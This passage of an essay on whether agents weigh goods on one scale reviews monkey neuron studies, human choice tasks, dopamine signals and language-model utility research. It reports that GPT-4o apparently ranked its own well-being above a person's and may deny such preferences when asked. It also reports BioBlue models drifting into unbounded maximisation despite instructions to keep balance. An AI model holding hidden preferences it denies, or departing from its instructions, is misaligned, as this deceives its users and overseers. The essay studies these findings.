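Klopf's definition resembles this ranking, since a heterostat must move towards a maximum but need not reach it. The definition suits his neuron well because the synapses have finite limits, so in a given environment there is a highest value that the neuron can approach, even though its learning rule prevents it from getting there. EverBetter Wine has no highest value to approach, and as with the forager's fruit, each postponement improves the plan without providing any wine.

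Klopf's formula for μ covers a limited stretch of time, but this doesn't ensure that the owner ever drinks. If the owner looks 30 days ahead, the best plan is to drink on day 30. Tomorrow the 30 days will end one day later, so the best plan will be to drink one day later too. If the owner makes a new plan each morning, this delay repeats and the bottle is never opened, even though each morning's choice has a maximum.

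Klopf's neuron avoids this problem because it doesn't plan. Feedback affects it for only a few seconds after it fires, so it would strengthen whatever led to a sip and never learn to wait for the wine to improve. To cover agents that plan, the definition would have to require a rise in the reward the agent receives, as well as in the reward it expects. An owner who drank the wine after 1,000 days would meet that condition, even knowing that it would have been better the next day.

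## What animals, people and trained models do

Only experiments can show whether real agents have one scale, since arguments can only establish what would follow if they did. Researchers usually start by offering an animal, a person or a language model pairs of options and testing whether one set of numbers fits the choices. Some also look for those numbers inside the brain or the model.

### Monkeys trading juices

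In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published the best-known experiment of this kind. They let monkeys choose between two juices in varying amounts, and worked out each monkey's exchange rate from its choices. For example, if a monkey is equally likely to choose one drop of grape juice or two drops of apple juice, a drop of grape is worth two of apple. While the monkeys chose, the researchers recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes.

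Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe three groups of cells from that experiment. *Offer value* cells fired according to the value of one of the juices on offer, *chosen value* cells according to the value of the juice the monkey picked, and a third group according to which juice it picked. Their firing did not depend on whether the juice was on the left or the right. The chosen value cells come closest to Klopf's idea of a currency in the nervous system, because they respond equally to one drop of grape juice and two drops of apple juice.

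Someone who doubts that a meal and an hour of safety share a common scale could still accept one for two fruit juices, because the juices are similar goods. Later experiments compared things that differ more. Orbitofrontal neurons also reflected how monkeys traded juice against delay and physical effort. Watson and Platt found that male macaques would give up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and that the neurons tracked this trade-off too. These results are evidence that goods of different kinds can share a common measure, but they don't show that every pair of goods does.

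The exchange rate isn't fixed, however. *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons*, a summary on the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz's website, describes monkeys that gradually became willing to give up less blackcurrant juice for the same amount of grape juice as they kept drinking a mixture of the two. The neurons' responses changed with the monkeys' choices. This is evidence against any theory that gives each good a constant weight. It fits both the drive model, in which a drink's value depends on what the animal already has, and a scalar reward whose state includes the animal's needs.

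The recordings have other limits. Experimenters usually train monkeys for a long time before recording from single cells, and this training might teach the animals to trade at steady rates. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that in rats, different groups of orbitofrontal cells encode the amount of food and the delay before it arrives. That may reflect differences between the species' brains or between the tasks. Stott and Redish (2015) point out in *Representations of Value in the Brain* that researchers have found many brain areas that track value, but still don't know how or where the brain encodes it.

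### How several rates can look like one

*Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making* describes how economists usually infer that if a person chooses A over B, A has the higher value for that person. Edmonds's complaint about circular explanations applies to this inference, which has a further problem even if the inferred values predict new choices well.

Suppose one forager always counts a portion of water as 1.6 portions of food but makes mistakes when two options are close in value. Another picks a rate at random between 1.2 and 2 each time it has to choose. The table shows how often the second forager chooses two portions of water over various amounts of food.

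| Portions of food on offer | How often it chooses the water |
|---|---|
| 2.4 | 100% |
| 2.8 | 75% |
| 3.2 | 50% |
| 3.6 | 25% |
| 4 | 0% |

With the right pattern of mistakes, the first forager would produce exactly the same percentages. A researcher who fitted a curve to either forager's choices would find a break-even point of 3.2 portions of food and report a rate of 1.6. That rate would describe the average of the second forager's choices, but not anything the forager uses to make them.

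A different experiment could sometimes distinguish the two foragers. If the second forager picked a rate each evening and kept to it until morning, its choices would be consistent within an evening but vary between evenings, while the first forager's mistakes would be scattered throughout. A forager that picked a new rate for every choice would be much harder to distinguish from the first, and researchers might need to examine its brain.

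Choices also don't always show what an agent is trying to do. Under the conditions of Keramati and Gutkin's proof, which Yoshida and colleagues restate, an observer who saw only the behaviour couldn't tell whether the animal was maximising reward or reducing its distance from a target.

### Changing the numbers in the brain

Recordings have a similar weakness, since a neuron may track value without affecting the choice. Experimenters can test whether it does by interfering with the neurons. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, a Washington University in St. Louis interview, Padoa-Schioppa describes two ways to do this. In one, monkeys saw two offers in sequence, and electrical stimulation during one of them affected only that offer.

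The other experiment relied on *range adaptation*: offer value cells adjust their firing to the range of values available. Suppose the firing of grape juice cells rises by 20 spikes a second as the juice's value goes from 0 to 10, while the firing of apple juice cells rises by the same amount as the value goes from 0 to 5. Two extra spikes a second then amount to one unit of value for grape but only half a unit for apple. When the researchers stimulated cells for both juices, the monkeys' choices shifted towards the juice whose value the stimulation raised more.

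Range adaptation resembles the rescaling that let some poisonous berries change the forager's choice. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* explains that uncorrected range adaptation would bias monkeys' choices arbitrarily. But the monkeys' preferences stayed the same when the range of offers changed, so some later stage of the decision must correct for the adaptation. The firing rates of offer value cells can't be the common scale by themselves, because the same rate represents different values in different settings.

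Damage to the region also makes choices less consistent. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe a study in which Camille and colleagues asked people to choose between combinations of foods. Patients with orbitofrontal damage made circular choices significantly more often than matched healthy people. In monkeys, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak stimulation disrupted the comparison between offers without altering the value of either.

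Together these experiments give the common-scale view its best support in animals. Changing the neural signal changes the choice, which counts against the suggestion that value is only an observer's summary of behaviour, at least for monkeys choosing between juices. The experiments don't show that the same cells would determine a choice between juice and escaping from a predator, or that the monkey maximises a total over its life.

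### A zoo paid by its smaller count

Experiments with people often build a common scale into the task. If participants collect points that the experimenter exchanges for money, they have a reason to convert everything into money, however they would otherwise weigh the goods. Their choices then show that they can use a common scale, but not that they had one before the experiment.

In *A Network for Computing Value Equilibrium in the Human Medial Prefrontal Cortex* (2019), Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues designed a task in which adding up rewards would be a mistake. Participants in a brain scanner stocked a virtual zoo. On each trial they chose between some lions and some elephants, and their earnings depended on whichever count was lower. A zoo with two lions and six elephants earned 2. Each zoo started empty, and a countdown showed how many trials were left.

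Juechems and Summerfield report that participants gave roughly equal weight to the sizes of the offers and the imbalance in their zoo. Activity in part of the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain's midline, tracked the imbalance. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a nearby region that many researchers associate with reward, tracked how much a choice corrected the imbalance and didn't depend on the total number of animals.

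The study is evidence against fixed weights, since the value of a lion depends on how many lions and elephants the zoo has. It is weaker evidence against a single reward, because someone who cared only about money would also keep the zoo balanced. In a zoo with two lions and six elephants, a third lion raises earnings from 2 to 3, while a seventh elephant adds nothing. That person would also have to consider the size of each offer, since a large delivery of elephants could raise earnings later, once the zoo had enough lions to match.

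Even the brain signals fit a single reward fairly well. The earlier method of adding a running total to the state would reward each choice by how much it raised the smaller count. Adding one lion earns 1 both in a zoo with two lions and six elephants and in a zoo with seven lions and eleven elephants. This reward doesn't depend on the total number of animals either. Maximising it would also require separate counts of lions and elephants. Juechems and Summerfield accept that converting both animals into money limits what the study can show.

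An older finding is harder to fit to one scale. Suppose people are evenly split between an expensive, high-quality camera and a cheap, lower-quality one. If a shop adds a third camera that is better and more expensive than both, more people choose the original expensive camera over the cheap one. Giving each camera a fixed number can't explain this, because adding the third wouldn't change the numbers of the other two.

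Juechems and Summerfield explain the effect as a preference for compromise, since people want both high quality and a low price. But fixed set points for price and quality would also give each camera a fixed score, so their explanation works only if the set points change with the menu, which their model allows. Shoppers may also be learning from the menu what a good camera normally costs. Either way, the effect is evidence against a scale that ignores the other options, whether it measures reward or distance from a set point. In monkeys, however, orbitofrontal cells that encoded the value of apple juice did so in the same way whether the alternative was grape juice or water.

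### Several dopamine signals

Dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons release widely in the brain, might still make a single reward signal seem plausible. In the textbook account, these neurons broadcast a *prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. If they all send the same number, the brain would seem to have the scalar signal that reinforcement learning assumes.

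*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) gathers findings against this account. Lee and colleagues (2024) reported that individual dopamine neurons encode different prediction errors, each linked to particular features of the situation. Weber and colleagues (2025) reported that several independent pathways carry reward signals from inside the body towards the dopamine system.

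These findings are evidence against the idea that every dopamine neuron carries the same signal. Whether they are also evidence against a single reward depends on what the different signals represent. Suppose the forager expects 5 units of reward at a site, 3 because of its smell and 2 because of the time of day, and it gets 7. One neuron might signal an error of 1.5 for the smell and another an error of 0.5 for the time, but both would be parts of a single error of 2 about a single reward. Signals from the separate stomach and throat pathways could also be combined later into a single reward.

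Hamidi and Deacon agree that having several drives is not enough to refute the reward hypothesis, since a fixed formula can combine them. They argue instead from the lethal limits on bodily variables. An animal may need to gather food while keeping its risk of death below a set limit, and a constrained goal like this can violate independence. Behaving at random, for example by foraging half the time, can then be strictly better than any fixed choice. An agent that maximises expected reward never needs to randomise if it knows its state fully.

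A useful test is whether an animal reliably prefers a lottery between two plans to either plan on its own, since that preference would be difficult to describe with one reward. Random-looking behaviour alone wouldn't be enough, because animals also vary what they do when they explore, when they make mistakes, or because a predictable animal is easier to catch. Hamidi and Deacon's argument comes from the mathematics of constraints, and the dopamine findings don't show that any animal has a goal of this form.

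### Agents made of modules

Zack Dulberg and colleagues compared the two designs directly in computer simulations in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). Their agents had to keep several internal variables near their set points. One kind of agent learned from a single reward that combined all the deviations, while the other had a separate learning module for each variable.

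Hamidi and Deacon cite the result as evidence for keeping objectives separate, since the modular agents did better in complex, changing environments. One advantage was that they explored more without the programmer having to add random moves. A forager with a single learner may settle at a good patch of seeds and learn little about the rest of the desert. A separate thirst module, which predicts no reward from the seeds, can pull the forager away as it gets thirsty, and the forager may discover a spring on the way.

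This supports Vamplew and colleagues' practical case for separate rewards. It also counts against the claim that a single reward is the best way to train an agent with many needs. But Silver and colleagues claimed only that a single reward is enough, and an agent that learns more slowly with one may still learn to meet its needs.

The comparison also needs a common scale, because the researchers have to weigh errors in one variable against errors in another to say that one agent kept its variables in better balance overall. The modular agent has only one body, so it has to turn its modules' estimates into one movement. If it adds them up, the units of the modules' rewards determine how much of one goal it gives up for another, as they did for the rabbit and the wolf. The simulations therefore show that an agent can learn its goals separately and still trade them off when it acts.

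### Language models forced to choose

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of the one-scale view in AI systems. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and required each model to answer "A" or "B". They asked most questions ten times and in both orders.

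Researchers estimated an average utility and a spread for each outcome from the model's answers. The model should choose the outcome with the higher average more reliably when the gap between the averages is larger. It should do so 84% of the time when the gap equals one standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities, and about 98% of the time when the gap is twice that. The better these predictions match a model's answers to new questions, the more closely it behaves as though it had a single scale of utility.

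The fit improved as models became more capable. The largest models' preferences formed a circle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. These results are evidence that a model's stated preferences are not just unrelated opinions.

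Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates from the numbers. For each good they fitted the curve *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, where *N* is the quantity, so that going from 1 to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. If two goods have the same *a*, one unit of the first is worth ten of the second when the first has a *b* about 2.3*a* higher. They estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. They note that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

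The design may make a complete ranking look more likely than it is, because a model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't reply that neither outcome is better. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" regardless of the order of the options, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a way of expressing indifference. Averaging over the two orders turns these answers into an even split, and the utilities then fit the model's other answers much better.

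But an even split could also come from a gap in the model's ranking. Raz's example suggests how to tell the difference. Suppose a model splits evenly between receiving a horse and a kayak. If it is indifferent, adding $10 to the kayak should make it favour the kayak. If it still splits evenly, though it prefers a kayak with $10 to a kayak alone, indifference isn't the explanation. Many of the comparisons are also easy. Almost any agent would rank a kayak above an asteroid impact, so a low rate of circles among random triples is weak evidence about hard cases such as the two careers.

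Time is another difficulty for the simplest scalar view. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums up to five years later. Their main analysis excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve. As models became more capable, a *hyperbolic* curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, fitted their answers better than a constant discount factor.

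Suppose a sum that is *n* months away is worth 1/(1 + 0.1*n*) of its face value. An agent that discounts this way prefers $1,000 now to $1,300 in six months, which is worth about $813. If both payments are delayed by two years, it prefers the $1,300, which is then worth $325, to the $1,000, which is worth about $294. It would therefore change its mind as the dates approached. The experiment didn't test for such reversals, because one option was always $1,000 immediately, but the curve is evidence against a single fixed discount factor.

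### From answers to actions

A model's ranking of described outcomes may have little influence on what it does. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60% of the time. That is far above chance if there are many paintings, but the utilities don't explain the other nearly 40% of answers.

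They also trained simple programs, called probes, to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. In the largest models, the probes did nearly as well as the utilities fitted to the models' answers. Like a recording from a monkey's neuron, this shows that the information is present. To show that the model uses it to choose, researchers would have to change the activity and see whether the choices changed, as researchers did with the monkeys by stimulating their brains.

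Even if a model has exchange rates, training can change them. Mazeika and colleagues simulated an assembly of American citizens and trained a small Llama model on its preferences. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the values of current models.

Pihlakas and colleagues got a less orderly result in *BioBlue* (2025), the tests of language models with set points mentioned earlier. Their models had to act repeatedly, for example to keep a quantity near a target or balance several goals. Some began well and then drifted into pushing one quantity up without limit, although the instructions asked for balance. This is a reason not to expect a model to behave like a homeostat just because it understands a description of one. Consistent answers to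 separate questions are also poor evidence of how a model will act over a long series of steps, because it could rank every outcome sensibly and still lose track of its targets.

The models could have drifted in this apparently heterostatic way without maximising anything, because a language model tends to continue patterns in the text it has already seen, including the record of its own actions. If it has increased a quantity five times in a row, it may do so again just because that continues the pattern. Researchers could test this by giving the model the current quantities and targets without the record of its earlier actions. The model should then return to balance if it had been copying itself, but keep increasing the quantity if it had been maximising it.
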